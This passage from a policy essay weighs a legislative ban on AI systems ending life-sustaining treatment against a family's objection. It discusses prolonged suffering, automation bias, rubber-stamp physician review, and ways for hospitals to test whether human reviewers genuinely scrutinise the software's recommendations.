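Given these difficulties, a legislature might forbid any AI to end life-sustaining treatment while the family objects. The ban would cover only the third and fourth roles, so doctors, committees and judges could still override the daughter and use AI forecasts in doing so. It would prevent a hidden flaw in an AI from killing patients at many hospitals before anyone noticed, stop hospitals from presenting a financial decision as the output of a neutral machine, and guarantee that the daughter could argue her case to a person.

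The ban could leave some patients suffering for longer. Robert Fine's Mr J moaned and grimaced while his family refused pain relief. The formal process in Texas takes at least 33 days, so if an AI could have correctly ended treatment for a patient like him on the first day, the ban would prolong his pain by more than a month. On Singer's view, legislators who could foresee this would share responsibility for it, just as they would for a wrongful death if they allowed the AI to rule.

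Some of that harm is avoidable, since doctors can often relieve pain without ending life support. An AI that detected signs of pain could call for an urgent review without any power over the patient's dialysis. The ban is hardest to defend when doctors cannot relieve a patient's pain, the family will not agree to end life support, and a human decision takes weeks. A faster committee or court would help these patients too, and would leave a person responsible for the result.

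A ban on AI making the final decision would do more harm if AI became much better than people at settling the facts. Suppose that in 1,000 disputes about prognosis, committees get 50 wrong and an AI gets 20 wrong. If the committees ignored the AI, the ban would lead to 30 extra mistakes. If they learned to rely on it for factual questions, they could avoid most of those mistakes and still make the final decision. Brendel resists an absolute rule, saying that "always" is a strong word, but she finds it hard to imagine wanting to give up human involvement in such consequential decisions. Furlan and colleagues also call their conclusions provisional.

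The more practical worry is that hospitals could obey the ban while doctors simply approve whatever the software recommends. A doctor who approves every recommendation in a few seconds satisfies the wording of the ban, but the man's life depends on the software just as it would without the doctor. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for public bodies in London, calls for human review that is more than "a token gesture". Under the UK's data protection rules, anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The EU requires designers to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by a system's design or the setting in which people use it. For example, a tired doctor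 with ten minutes for each case may know about automation bias and still approve the software's recommendation.

A doctor who always agrees with the system may still be thinking about each case, so a hospital cannot judge its reviewers by their agreement rate unless it also knows how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor catches every error, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so such a record would be strong evidence that the doctor is missing mistakes. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, the chance rises to about 37%, and the same record is little evidence of that.

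It could find out more by planting test cases with deliberate errors, such as a scan from the wrong patient, and counting how many the doctors catch. It could also require doctors to write down their own prognosis and reasons before they see the machine's. Henke J, an English judge who refused in 2024 to "rubber stamp" a hospital's plan, thought a court had no role if it had no real choice to make. The Court of Appeal disagreed with her about whether such cases belong in court, but her worry also applies to a doctor reviewing a machine's judgment. If the doctor has no time to examine the man, no access to the evidence and no practical freedom to disagree, the signature adds nothing, and the daughter is in effect contesting a decision made by the machine.
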